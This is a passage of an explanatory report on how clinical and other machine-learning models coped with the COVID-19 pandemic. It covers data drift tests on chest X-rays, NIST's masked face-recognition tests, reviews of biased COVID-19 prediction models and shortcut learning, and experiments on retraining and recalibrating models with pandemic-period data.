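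The yearly figures are more useful for showing trends that began before 2020. At the community hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose by 1.3 percentage points between 2018 and 2019, then from 13.1% in 2019 to 17.2% in 2021. At the earlier pace, it would have reached about 15.6% in 2021, so the trend from before the pandemic could account for more than half of the later increase. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think the share probably rose because patients' records contained more observations each year. At the heart centre, where records also grew, the sepsis alert rate stayed between 12% and 13%.

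The calibration of the sepsis and delirium models shifted at the community hospital, and the sepsis model's shifted slightly at the heart centre. The kidney models remained well calibrated. The team suspects the difference comes from how they identified cases. They identified kidney injury using a standard based on laboratory values, but sepsis and delirium using the diagnosis codes entered at discharge, which can change with a hospital's coding habits.

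### Chest X-rays and monitoring without outcomes

To calculate AUROC or AUPR, a hospital needs to know what happened to its patients, and finding out can take weeks or months. A faster check is to compare new inputs with old ones. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues tried this in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), using 239,235 chest X-rays taken from 2016 to 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a group of hospitals in Mississauga, Canada. Their model looks for 14 kinds of finding, including pneumonia.

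The researchers reduced each X-ray to a list of 512 numbers that describes the image and added the model's 14 predictions. They then compared samples of 500 X-rays from periods at least 30 days apart, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It is based on a score for how similar any two X-rays are:

MMD² = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

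If both samples come from the same distribution, two X-rays from different samples are about as similar as two from the same sample, and the result is close to zero. To check whether a larger result could be due to chance, the program repeatedly shuffles the X-rays between the samples and recalculates it. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the original. The researchers counted a p-value below 0.05 as a detected change.

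The model's average AUROC was fairly stable during the first wave. The combined test of images and predictions still detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the wave, but with a delay. Sampling may explain part of the delay. Fewer people came for X-rays in spring 2020, and when a 30-day period had fewer than 500 images, the researchers extended it until they had enough.

The AUROC may have stayed stable because COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings. A model could correctly report cloudy areas in both lungs without identifying a new disease. Averages can also hide problems with individual findings. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the averaged measures moved by less than 3%, while results for some findings moved more. But tracking every finding separately would give staff many noisy charts to interpret.

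The accuracy figures also depended on automatic labels, which came from a program that recorded the findings mentioned in radiologists' reports. If radiologists began to describe X-rays differently during the pandemic, the program could have mislabelled some of them, and the measured accuracy might have been too high or too low. Kore and colleagues raised this as a general risk but did not measure it for the first wave.

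The researchers also altered samples artificially to find out how large a change had to be for the test to detect it. With samples of 4,000 X-rays, the combined test detected an increase in male patients only when the team replaced about 40% of the new sample with X-rays of men. With samples of 500, it did not detect even the largest increase they tried, 50%. It did detect the first wave with samples of 500, so the first wave probably altered the images much more than a change in the balance of men and women would. Replacing 5% of a sample with X-rays of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the test, but for patients aged 65 and over it took 30%. The researchers could not explain this difference, but it means that a hospital might miss a change affecting mainly older patients.

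Frequent testing can also produce false alarms. If nothing changes, a test with a cut-off of 0.05 still gives a positive result one time in twenty. Over twelve independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 46%. The researchers did not correct for repeated testing.

Even a real change in the inputs may do no harm. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, a later paper on chest X-rays, examines what staff should do when tests of the images and tests of the predictions disagree. Concept drift that occurs while the inputs look the same is worse for patients, because a test that compares only inputs and predictions can't detect it.

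Kore and colleagues therefore recommend using these tests alongside accuracy checks, for example to decide when to pay experts to label new X-rays. The tests can also show that the patients sampled for a routine accuracy check no longer match the overall patient mix. Suppose staff check 90 outpatients and 10 inpatients every month, and the model is right for 92% of outpatients and 80% of inpatients. They will estimate its accuracy at about 91%. If a lockdown reverses those proportions among all patients, the model's true accuracy falls to about 81%, but the estimate will stay at 91% until someone changes the sample.

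### Face recognition with digital masks

Hospitals changed in many ways at once in 2020, so none of these studies can isolate a single cause. With face recognition, researchers could isolate the effect of a mask by adding one to a photograph and changing nothing else. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already regularly tested commercial algorithms. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) used 6.2 million photographs of a million people to test 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic.

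The algorithms had to decide whether a good-quality photograph from an application for immigration benefits showed the same person as a poorer one taken at a US border crossing. The researchers used software to draw masks on the border photographs. An algorithm gives each pair a similarity score, and the researchers set the threshold for a match so that no more than one impostor in 100,000 would pass.

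The most accurate algorithms wrongly rejected about 0.3% of photo pairs showing the same person without a mask, and about 5% when a mask covered most of the nose. Some other algorithms that rejected fewer than 1% of these pairs without masks rejected between 20% and 50% with them, so an algorithm's error rate on unmasked faces was a poor guide to its error rate on masked ones.

The median algorithm's errors rose about tenfold with a mask below the nose, 25-fold with one that covered the nose in the usual way, and 36-fold with one that reached almost to the eyes. Wide masks caused about twice as many errors as rounder ones. Black masks usually caused more errors than light-blue ones, but the researchers could not explain why.

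At the same threshold, masks usually reduced wrongful acceptances slightly, by less than a factor of two. This left some room to lower the threshold for masked faces, but probably not enough to undo a large rise in wrongful rejections, because masks hide much of the information in a face. A second attempt might not help either. If rejections were random, a 5% error rate would fall to 0.25% after two tries, but an algorithm that consistently fails on a certain person in a certain mask will fail again.

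Drawing the masks digitally let the researchers compare each face with and without one, but it didn't reproduce the varied fit, patterns and logos of cloth masks, or the way a dark mask can make a camera overexpose the skin around the eyes. The tests covered only comparisons between two photographs, not searches for one face among many, and did not include the human officers who often deal with a rejected traveller. Ngan and colleagues advised organisations to test their own algorithm on pictures of people in real masks.

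In November 2020 the same team published results for 65 algorithms submitted since mid-March (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*). The median rate of wrongful rejections with masks was about 25% lower than among the earlier algorithms, and some developers cut their rates by as much as a factor of ten. A chart in slides by NIST (2020) shows a fall from 43% before March 2020 to 5% in July. The best algorithms rejected between 2.4% and 5% of genuine pairs with masks, about the same as the leading algorithms had on uncovered faces in mid-2017. Others that were accurate on uncovered faces still rejected 10% to 40%. NIST didn't know which developers had designed their software with masks in mind, so it couldn't say how much of the improvement came from deliberate work on masks.

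In the second round, most algorithms also accepted between 10 and 100 times as many impostors at the same threshold when the faces in both photographs were masked. A system designed to let through one impostor in 100,000 could let through as many as one in 1,000. An airport might make such a comparison if it photographed masked passengers at check-in and again at the gate. Two algorithms, from Idemia and Pensees, kept a nearly constant rate whether or not the faces were masked. The researchers suggested that software could first check for masks, then compare only the area around the eyes if either face was covered.

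NIST continued the masked-face tests after 2020. They eventually received 263 submissions, according to *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a page by Neurotechnology, which took part and says its own algorithm came third at matching masked faces to uncovered ones. A high rank doesn't show how many genuine travellers an algorithm would reject. NIST was still updating its general tests of one-to-one matching in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. But progress on uncovered faces would not necessarily carry over to masked ones, because in 2020 algorithms with similar accuracy on uncovered faces differed widely on masked ones.

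## Tools built or repurposed for COVID-19 patients

In early 2020, researchers who wanted to predict COVID-19 usually had data from a few hundred patients or fewer, whereas NIST had millions of photographs for its mask tests. They went ahead because laboratory tests were scarce and wards were filling up. Software that recognised the disease from a chest scan, a routine blood sample or a recorded cough could have replaced a missing test, and predictions of which patients would get worse could have helped doctors decide who needed an intensive-care bed.

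### Many models, few patients

*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) is a living review in the medical journal BMJ, which the team updated as new papers appeared. By 7 April 2020 they had found 66 models in 51 studies. Of these, 47 were for diagnosis (34 of them used medical images), 16 predicted how patients would fare, and three predicted who in the general population would be admitted to hospital.

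The final version covers papers up to February 2021 and has 731 entries from 412 studies. At least 225 of the entries are tests of an existing model on new patients, so there are fewer than 731 different models.

In the later papers on prognosis, teams developed their models on a median of 414 patients, 74 of whom had the outcome being predicted. Some early teams had far fewer patients. One developed a model for severe disease in children on 105 patients, eight of them severely ill, and tested it on the same 105. The model got a perfect score, but this is weak evidence of how well it would work on other children. *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic medical records* describes a CT score, first used for avian influenza, that reached an AUROC of 0.90 in 27 patients.

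The outcomes in these records were often incomplete too. Suppose that when a researcher downloads the data, 20 of a hospital's 100 patients have died, 30 have gone home and 50 are still on the wards. Several teams left out patients who were still in hospital, which in this example would give a death rate of 40%. If five of those 50 later die, the true rate is 25%, so a model trained only on the finished cases will overstate the risk of death.

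The labels for diagnostic models usually came from RT-PCR, the standard laboratory test, which misses some infections. *Artificial Intelligence for COVID-19*, an early review, reported that a system called COVNet detected 90% of cases on CT scans, in under five seconds each, compared with 71% to 80% for RT-PCR. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, object to such comparisons. If RT-PCR supplies the labels, an infected patient with a negative test is labelled healthy and a model that detects the infection is marked wrong, so accuracy calculated from those labels cannot show that a model is better than the test.

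### What the two reviews found

Roberts and colleagues looked only at models that used chest X-rays or CT scans. They searched for papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020, screened the full text of 415 and kept 319. Pairs of reviewers then checked whether each paper explained its method well enough for others to repeat it, and rejected 258 that did not. Among the rejected deep learning papers, 61% did not adequately explain how the team chose its final model, and 58% did not adequately explain how it prepared the images.

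The reviewers examined the other 61 papers in detail (62 in the later journal version). Both reviews used the PROBAST checklist, which covers the choice of patients, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. A "high risk of bias" means that the reported accuracy is probably too high, but it doesn't prove that the model fails.

| | Wynants and colleagues, final version | Roberts and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
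| Subject | Risk of catching COVID-19 or of a bad outcome | Diagnosis and prognosis from chest images |
| Assessed in detail | 606 models and validations | 61 papers |
| High risk of bias | 545 (90%) | 54 (89%) |
| Unclear risk | 32 (5%) | 7 (11%) |
| Low risk | 29 (5%) | None |

The BMJ team dropped diagnostic models from the final assessment because laboratory tests had become widely available after the summer of 2020, which removed much of the need for those models.

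Among the 606 entries, the most common faults were samples that were too small (67%) and poor or incomplete performance checks (56%). Wynants and colleagues found calibration plots for only about a quarter. Yet 151 entries had serious problems only in the analysis, not in their patients, inputs or outcomes. The reviewers think better statistical methods could have prevented many of those problems.

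Roberts and colleagues concluded that none of the 61 models they examined was of potential clinical use. The University of Cambridge stated that none of "more than 300" models was suitable for patients. The review does not support the larger number, because its team rejected most papers for poor documentation and wrote that this was not a judgement on the algorithms. Some of the rejected papers had appeared in leading journals, including Radiology and Cell. The reviewers also assessed papers and did not run the models on new patients, so even for the 61, they found only that nobody had shown the models to be fit for use.

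Some of their ratings depended on rules of thumb. For example, they marked a model down if it was trained on fewer than 500 COVID-19 images, and they admit that this limit may not suit deep learning. But several of the other faults would have misled doctors regardless of sample size.

### Duplicate images and children's X-rays

About half of the 61 papers used public collections of images. Anyone could add to many of these collections, and nobody guaranteed that a patient labelled as having COVID-19 had tested positive. People also merged collections and released the results under new names, creating what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets". The makers of one merged three collections without realising that one already contained another.

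Duplicate images can inflate a model's measured accuracy when copies are in both the training data and the test data. Suppose 100 of 200 test images were also in the training data. The model classifies all 100 copies correctly because it was trained on them, and it classifies 70 of the 100 new images correctly. Its reported accuracy is 85%, but a hospital should expect 70%. Researchers can make the same mistake within a single collection by putting slices from one patient's CT scan in both the training data and the test data.

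Sixteen of the 61 papers took their comparison images from a set of X-rays of children aged one to five, often without mentioning the children's ages. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could score well by distinguishing small chests from large ones. On an adult ward, such a model might label nearly everyone as infected.

A test on patients from another hospital would have exposed many of these faults, but 47 of the 61 papers tested their models only on images from the same source as the training data. Thirteen used what they described as outside data. In one of those, the outside set included training images because the researchers had not noticed that it combined collections they had already used.

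### Models that recognised the source of an X-ray

A model has learned a shortcut when it relies on something that happens to accompany the disease in the training data instead of on signs of the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated how far shortcuts explained the high scores in published work.

The researchers first trained a neural network as several other teams had. The COVID-19 images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, gathered from scientific papers and websites. The images without COVID-19 came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays taken at one hospital in the United States. Because the positive and negative images came from separate collections, the network could tell them apart by any consistent difference between the collections, such as the style of the lettering.

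The network did very well on unseen X-rays from the same two collections, but it lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. If the researchers measured that loss relative to 0.5, the AUROC for random guessing, the network's AUROC would have fallen from nearly 1 to about 0.75.

In the reverse experiment, the researchers trained a network on the Valencia images. They expected it to have fewer shortcuts to learn because the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region. To their surprise, this network also performed well on images from its own dataset and poorly on images from elsewhere. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two sets dated from different periods. These differences may have been enough for the network to learn shortcuts.

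Simpler networks lost as much performance as complex ones, so a greater tendency of complex networks to use shortcuts did not seem to explain the gap. The two collections might also have defined COVID-19 differently, since images in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

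To see what the network was using, the researchers made saliency maps, which score each part of an image by its effect on the prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the edges of the picture, or the diaphragm. The researchers also trained a generative adversarial network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but also the lettering and the borders.

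Finally, they tested the lettering's effect directly by swapping the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The swap multiplied the model's odds, p ÷ (1 − p) for an output probability p, by about a million for the negative image (a log-odds increase of 13.85) and divided them by about 280 for the positive image (a decrease of 5.63). The team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size for comparison. Judging by the published p-values, only four raised the negative image's score by more than the lettering did, and none lowered the positive image's by more. The lettering plainly affected the diagnosis, but the exact sizes of the effects mean little because the test used only one pair of images.

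Roberts and colleagues describe a cruder demonstration by other researchers, who removed the lungs from the X-rays. A model could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUROC between 0.92 and almost 1, and could classify images as COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.68.

Testing a model at another hospital will not reveal every shortcut. In many hospitals, patients who are too ill to stand often have their X-rays taken from the front instead of the back. A model that had learned to recognise the view would do fairly well in all of them, even though it detected only that the patient could not stand. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise the view and the patient's sex in X-rays from both sources. They conclude that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. They measured how much performance was lost on outside images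 but not how much of the rest came from shared shortcuts, so "a minority" is a reasonable inference rather than a measurement.

How people assemble the images seems to matter a great deal. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that tests found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three came from the same Spanish project as DeGrave's positive images. This result and DeGrave's can both be right, because DeGrave and colleagues took their negative images from a different collection, and because a dataset without differences in sharpness may still have differences in lettering or posture.

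More data may not prevent shortcut learning. If a hospital doubles the number of X-rays but keeps the same two sources, a model can still infer the diagnosis from the lettering on the images. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which presents software for finding such problems before training, lists shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of usable models.

### Blood tests and coughs

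A careless choice of patients can also make a model that uses blood tests look more accurate than it is. Roland, Böck and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*, used records from a hospital in Linz, Austria, to predict RT-PCR results from routine blood tests, age, sex and type of admission. They used 1,037 positive cases from 2020, and their negative cases were patients who had tested negative in 2020 and about 70,000 patients from 2019, before the virus reached Austria.

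The team tested six kinds of model in three ways. The first test set aside a random fifth of all patients, and the second set aside a random fifth of only the 2020 patients. In the third, the models were trained on records up to October 2020 and tested on patients from November and December. The table gives the results for XGBoost.

| Patients in the test | Share positive | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
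| Random, from 2019 and 2020 | 1.2% | 0.963 | 0.556 |
| Random, from 2020 only | 8.2% | 0.917 | 0.622 |
| November and December 2020 | 31.6% | 0.814 | 0.708 |

AUROC fell at each step for all six kinds of model. AUPR rose only because positive patients became much more common, so a paper that reported AUPR alone could have presented the worst result as the best.

The first drop came from a change in the negative patients. Someone who came in with a broken leg in 2019 is easy to tell from a COVID-19 patient. In 2020, doctors mostly tested people they already suspected of having the disease, and many of those who tested negative had similar symptoms and probably similar blood results. The second test is closer to the decision a doctor faces.

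Roland and colleagues attribute the second drop to changes over time, such as new variants, new testing habits and the changing mix of patients. That is plausible, but the models in the third test were also trained on far fewer positive cases. Only 291 positive cases dated from before November, and the team trained on 80% of its earlier data, so the training set had roughly 230 positive cases, compared with about 620 in the second test. A fairer comparison would have limited the second test's training set to 230 positive cases as well. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the fall from 0.917 to 0.814 was due to changes over time.

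The same objection applies to their models for predicting which COVID-19 patients would die, although the loss in performance was small. The best AUROC fell from 0.881 with random splits to 0.857 on the later months.

Timing still matters to a hospital, whatever the cause, because a model in use can be trained only on past data. The researchers imitated this constraint by training a model on data up to October, measuring its accuracy in November and using it in December. Its AUROC was significantly lower in December than in November.

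Diagnosis by cough had a similar weakness. Several groups reported in 2020 and 2021 that software could recognise COVID-19 from a phone recording, which would have been cheap and quick. But people with COVID-19 were more likely to have symptoms than the people in the comparison group, so the software might only detect that someone was ill. Harry Coppock and colleagues in Britain later tested this approach on recordings from more than 67,000 people with known test results. The AUROC was about 0.85 at first, but it fell to about 0.62 when they compared infected and uninfected people who had reported similar symptoms and matched on other characteristics. A symptom questionnaire did at least as well as the recordings.

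### An existing score for a new disease

Hospitals could use existing models instead of waiting for new ones. Epic's Deterioration Index, which estimates an inpatient's risk of getting worse, was already in the record software of many US hospitals. Some began using it for COVID-19 patients before anyone had published a test of it on those patients.

One of the first such tests, by Singh and colleagues in 2021, found an AUROC of 0.79, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. That matches the average across seven studies with about 543,000 hospital stays and is close to the 0.80 that Epic had reported. The index therefore seems to have ranked COVID-19 patients about as well as it ranked others. The review warns of selection bias because Singh and colleagues included only people with COVID-19, but those are the right patients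 to study for a hospital deciding whether to use the index on a COVID-19 ward.

The index ranked patients decently but was not safe to rely on. At a threshold of 69, it flagged 39% of the patients who later deteriorated, and 74% of the patients it flagged did deteriorate. If 26 of every 100 patients deteriorate, consistent with the "more than a quarter" in that study, the index would flag about 14, of whom ten would deteriorate. Of the 86 patients it didn't flag, 16 would also deteriorate, or nearly one in five.

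At this threshold, the index could identify a small group, about a seventh of the patients, who needed close monitoring, but it could not identify patients who could be sent home. A hospital would need a second, much lower threshold for that, and patients who scored between the two would fall into neither group.

The review also gives a specificity of 80% for this threshold (the share of stable patients the index left unflagged), which is inconsistent with the other figures. With 74 stable patients in every 100, a specificity of 80% would produce about 15 false alarms, and only 40% of the flags would be correct. The other figures imply a specificity of about 95%.

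Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration* reports an AUROC of 0.631 for the Epic index over the first five days in hospital, against 0.800 for another index, MCURES. With both set to catch 80% of the high-risk patients, the Epic index would have raised false alarms for 46% of the other patients and MCURES for 24%. Chance explained almost none of the variation between results in the seven pooled studies, so the average of 0.79 is a poor guide to the result at any one hospital.

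The scientific literature does not show how many prediction tools hospitals used on COVID-19 patients. About four in ten of the 381 new prognostic models in the BMJ review were available in a form doctors could use immediately, such as a web calculator or a chart, but that does not mean doctors used them. Wynants and colleagues also found that doctors were using models that had never appeared in a scientific paper, and that some web calculators went live while the paper describing them was still under review.

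Regulators reviewed only some of these tools. In a declared emergency, the US Food and Drug Administration can authorise an unapproved medical product if it reasonably believes that the product may be effective, that the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. "May be effective" is a lower standard than ordinary approval requires, so an authorisation did not prove that a tool worked. The procedure also generally did not stop hospitals from applying a score in their own record software to a new group of patients, as they did with the Deterioration Index.

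### Tools that may have helped

*An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* describes a model that flagged 17 of 38 X-rays that a radiologist had first read as normal, all from patients who had tested positive. Such an early warning could keep an infected patient off a shared ward. But the result means little without the false-alarm rate, because a model that flagged 45% of all X-rays at random would have caught about as many. The test also used stored images, so it can't show whether any patient would have received better care.

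The BMJ review offers stronger candidates. Its final version names eight models with adequate performance in a study at low risk of bias:

| Model | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| QCovid (four models) | Hospital admission or death from COVID-19 in the UK population, separately for men and women |
| PRIEST | Death or need for organ support within 30 days, for emergency patients |
| ISARIC 4C Deterioration | Need for breathing support or intensive care, or death, for inpatients |
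| Carr's model | Intensive care or death, for inpatients |
| Xie's model | Death, for inpatients |

Most of these models use a few facts that staff already collect, such as age, breathing rate and oxygen level, and some also use a few blood results. None diagnoses COVID-19 from X-rays. An earlier update named two other models as promising, the Jehi model for diagnosis and the 4C Mortality Score, but at that stage Wynants and colleagues had rated every model at high or unclear risk of bias.

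The evidence for the eight is uneven. Xie's model is among them because of a test on 411 patients at a single British centre. That study accounted for all 22 of the review's tests on outside patients that had a low risk of bias, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.78. In the studies with a low risk of bias that developed new models, the range was 0.77 to 0.93.

QCovid is the tool best supported by evidence. Models for the general population, such as QCovid, typically used data from more than a million people, far more than models for hospital patients. An outside test found that QCovid underestimated the risk for high-risk people, and the researchers corrected this by recalibrating it. England's health service began using it in early 2021 to help decide whom to advise to stay at home and whom to vaccinate sooner.

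It is still hard to say how many people QCovid helped. The published tests measure how well it predicted admissions and deaths, but predictions can save lives only if someone acts on them. A fair trial would have compared people selected with QCovid against people selected by age and a list of illnesses, roughly the method the health service would have used otherwise. Later data can't answer this question because, as with the veterans' score, protecting high-risk people can make correct predictions look wrong.

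QCovid and similar models also went out of date quickly. Wynants and colleagues report that later tests gave reason to use all of these models with care, because vaccines, new variants, different treatments and changes in who got tested could make the predicted risks too high or too low. If a vaccine cuts everyone's risk of death by 80%, a predicted risk of 5% should be 1%, and recalibration can correct that. But if only older people have been vaccinated, an 80-year-old's risk might fall from 5% to 1% while an unvaccinated 60-year-old's risk stays at 2%. The model would then rank the two in the wrong order, and it would need vaccination status as an input to rank them correctly.

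Developers built the COVID-19 Vulnerability Index in the first weeks of the pandemic to find people at risk of a severe infection. Unlike QCovid, which worked before conditions changed, the index never worked for its purpose. There were too few COVID-19 records, so the developers trained it on US hospital admissions for pneumonia and similar illnesses. The version that other researchers later checked had an AUROC of 0.73 on such data. *Implementation of the COVID-19 Vulnerability Index Across an International Network* reports an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.56 on people who had COVID-19. A value below 0.5 means that the index tended to rank lower-risk people above higher-risk ones. It also did poorly on patients with influenza in several other databases, where the AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.68, so the novelty of COVID-19 was not its only problem.

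It also performed poorly on influenza patients in several other databases, where the AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.68, so its poor performance was not due only to the novelty of COVID-19.

When a model fails, a hospital needs to know whether it ever worked. Recent data can often repair a model that once worked, as recalibration did for QCovid. But adjusting the scores of a model that relies on the lettering on X-rays will not help, because it ranks the wrong patients highest. Hospitals can distinguish the two kinds of failure by testing a model on the intended patients before anyone relies on it, and then repeating the test. Most of the models in the two reviews never had a sound first test, so if one did badly in 2021, its users could not tell whether it had ever done well.

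## Experiments on retraining with pandemic-period data

By late 2020, the records available for retraining included months of pandemic data, and engineers had to decide whether to drop those months, give them less weight, mark them as a special period, or favour them as the most recent. Instacart had cut its training window to ten days, while DoorDash had extended its own to a year. Researchers have since compared several of these choices on the same data.

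### Four ways to treat the pandemic months

Training programs typically adjust a model's numbers to make a total error as small as possible. An engineer can give each past example its own weight in that total:

total error = sum of [weight × (actual outcome − prediction)²]

If every day in the training data has equal weight, a day in 2017 counts as much as yesterday. An engineer can drop the pandemic months by setting their weights to 0, or reduce their influence by setting the weights between 0 and 1. To favour recent data, the engineer can make the weights shrink with age, for example by half every 30 days. To mark the pandemic months, the engineer keeps all the weights at 1 and adds an input that equals 1 during the pandemic and 0 at other times. The model can then estimate separately how much the pandemic raised or lowered the outcome.

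Dropping the pandemic months from the training data makes sense if the shock was temporary and has passed. But dropping two years also removes two winters of data and leaves the model with no lockdown data to learn from if another lockdown comes. Marking the months instead keeps the ordinary patterns in them, such as how much busier Saturdays are than Tuesdays. The engineer must still decide when to switch the mark off, and a single mark treats every lockdown alike, which is why it failed for Airbnb's forecasters.

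Giving more weight to recent data suits a lasting change, such as a permanent move to working from home. Giving less weight to the pandemic months is a compromise for when nobody knows how much of the change will last. Often only part of it does. In 2021, for example, cold weather might have raised electricity demand as much as it did before the pandemic, while demand on weekday mornings stayed lower. A forecaster would then want to keep the old estimate of temperature's effect and relearn the daily pattern, but cannot do both with a single weight for the whole period.

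### A short and a long training window

As at Instacart, a short window offers fresher data but less of it. The best choice also depends on whether the change lasts, as an invented example shows. A hospital admits ten patients a day with the same disease. Until 30 days ago 20% of them died, but since then the rate has been 10%. The hospital estimates the current rate from its most recent patients, and its estimate can be wrong in two ways. Patients from before the change pull it upwards (bias), and a small number of patients makes it unsteady (noise). The two combine as follows:

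typical error² = bias² + noise²

| Window | Patients | Average estimate | Typical error if the rate stays at 10% | Typical error if it returns to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 100 | 10% | 3.0 points | 10.4 points |
| 30 days | 300 | 10% | 1.7 points | 10.1 points |
| 60 days | 600 | 15% | 5.2 points | 5.2 points |
| 120 days | 1,200 | 17.5% | 7.6 points | 2.7 points |

If a change in the data lasts, the best training window starts on the day the change happened. If it reverses, the longest window works best. A hospital therefore has to guess whether the change will last when it chooses a window.

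The choice is harder when outcomes take weeks to observe. If the hospital counts deaths within 28 days, then 30 days after the change it has complete outcomes for only the first two days of new patients. A death rate estimated from those 20 people would typically be off by about 7 percentage points.

### Precautions taken before the pandemic

In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) tested whether engineers could have protected a model in advance by favouring recent records. They studied surgical patients at the same Munich hospital as Andonov and colleagues and predicted the same outcome, death in hospital. They built 269 models from 102,666 cases between June 2014 and December 2019, using AutoML, software that produces many models of different types with little human effort. The table gives average results.

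| Test patients | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Validation set, 2014–2019 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| January–March 2020 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| April–May 2020 | 0.87 | 0.07 |

The researchers emphasise the fall from early 2020 to the first wave, in which AUPR dropped by more than two-thirds. But the models had done unusually well in early 2020. Compared with the validation set, AUPR in the first wave was about 40% lower and AUROC only 0.03 lower. The two 2020 groups included 49 and 22 deaths, so chance could have affected both results. The very low p-values in the paper don't remove this doubt, because they come from comparing the scores of many models on the same few deaths.

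The team then built new models with three precautions. It gave older data less weight, with weights rising in equal steps from 1/2040 on the first day to 1 on the last. It trained only on the 11,161 cases from June to December 2019. It also rescaled each numerical input by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. None of these prevented the decline, and training only on the recent cases also lowered most models' pre-pandemic AUPR.

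The weighting test may be less informative than it sounds, because the paper describes the weights as applied to the input features. If the team multiplied the feature values by the weights, it changed the data for earlier cases instead of giving those cases less influence. A 60-year-old from the middle of the period, for example, would have entered the training data as a 30-year-old.

Records that end in December 2019 contain no pandemic data, so giving 2019 more weight than 2014 can help a model follow slow trends but can't prepare it for a sudden change in a new direction. The team also tried rescaling the pandemic patients' data by those patients' own averages, which a hospital could do only after the change, and performance still fell. No model in the study was trained on pandemic outcomes, so the results don't show whether a hospital should retrain on them.

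### Survival models that updated themselves

In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) used records of 34,912 COVID-19 patients at Northwell Health, a hospital group in the New York area. Their main model uses six inputs available at admission, such as age and blood results, to estimate a patient's chance of surviving 28 days. They trained it on patients admitted before 23 April 2020, then simulated its use on 25,677 patients admitted over the next two years.

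A program checked the model on a window of 2,000 patients, moving the window forward 500 patients at a time. It calculated the average gap between predicted and observed survival, a measure called the integrated calibration index. If the gap exceeded 3 percentage points, the program updated the model using the patients in the window. It applied the updated model only after the 28-day follow-up, since a real hospital would not have known the outcomes sooner. The researchers also ran the experiment as if outcomes were known immediately, and found those results too optimistic.

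Most of the updates they tested left the original inputs in place. The one they chose for the main model, logistic recalibration, changes only two numbers:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Changing *a* moves every prediction up or down, and changing *b* spreads the predictions out or draws them together. A simpler version changes only *a*. Refitting re-estimates the weight of every input.

| Version of the main model | Average calibration gap | AUROC |
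|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 11.9 points | 0.758 |
| Change *a* only | 2.1 points | 0.753 |
| Change *a* and *b* | 1.6 points | 0.755 |
| Refit with the same inputs | 1.4 points | 0.749 |
| Choose inputs again and refit | 1.9 points | 0.758 |

Changing one number achieved over 90% of the largest improvement, probably because survival had risen from 77.0% among the early patients to 89.1% among the later ones. That 12.1-point rise is almost the same size as the fixed model's gap, so the main correction needed was to raise every patient's predicted chance of survival. The problem barely showed in the AUROC, as with the veterans' risk score.

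To measure how the gap would affect decisions, the researchers calculated net benefit, which credits a model for correct interventions and subtracts a penalty for needless ones. Over a wide range of thresholds, the fixed model's net benefit was negative, so intervening for nobody would have scored better than following the model. After the updates, net benefit was generally positive.

More thorough updating did not rank patients better. With XGBoost, reselecting the inputs and refitting the model lowered AUROC from 0.762 to 0.736. At the later death rate, 2,000 patients include only about 220 deaths, which is enough to correct one or two parameters but a small number for rebuilding a model.

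Because the window counted patients instead of days, its length varied with the pandemic. At the first wave's admission rate, 2,000 patients would have arrived in about 11 days. Over the next two years, the same number took about 55 days on average. A surge supplies enough data for a shorter window, but a window in a quiet summer can contain patients from the previous wave.

The researchers chose the window size and the 3-point trigger by running the simulation on data up to November 2021, which covers most of the evaluation period. The updated models may therefore look somewhat better than they would have in live use, but this is unlikely to account for a reduction from 11.9 points to 1.6.

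### Electricity demand in the French lockdown

Electricity producers have to match supply to demand closely because they can store little electricity, and the French grid operator publishes consumption for every half-hour. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020) is by Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, who all worked at the electricity company EDF. Under these conditions, they could measure the effect of adapting forecasting models more precisely than most hospitals or companies could.

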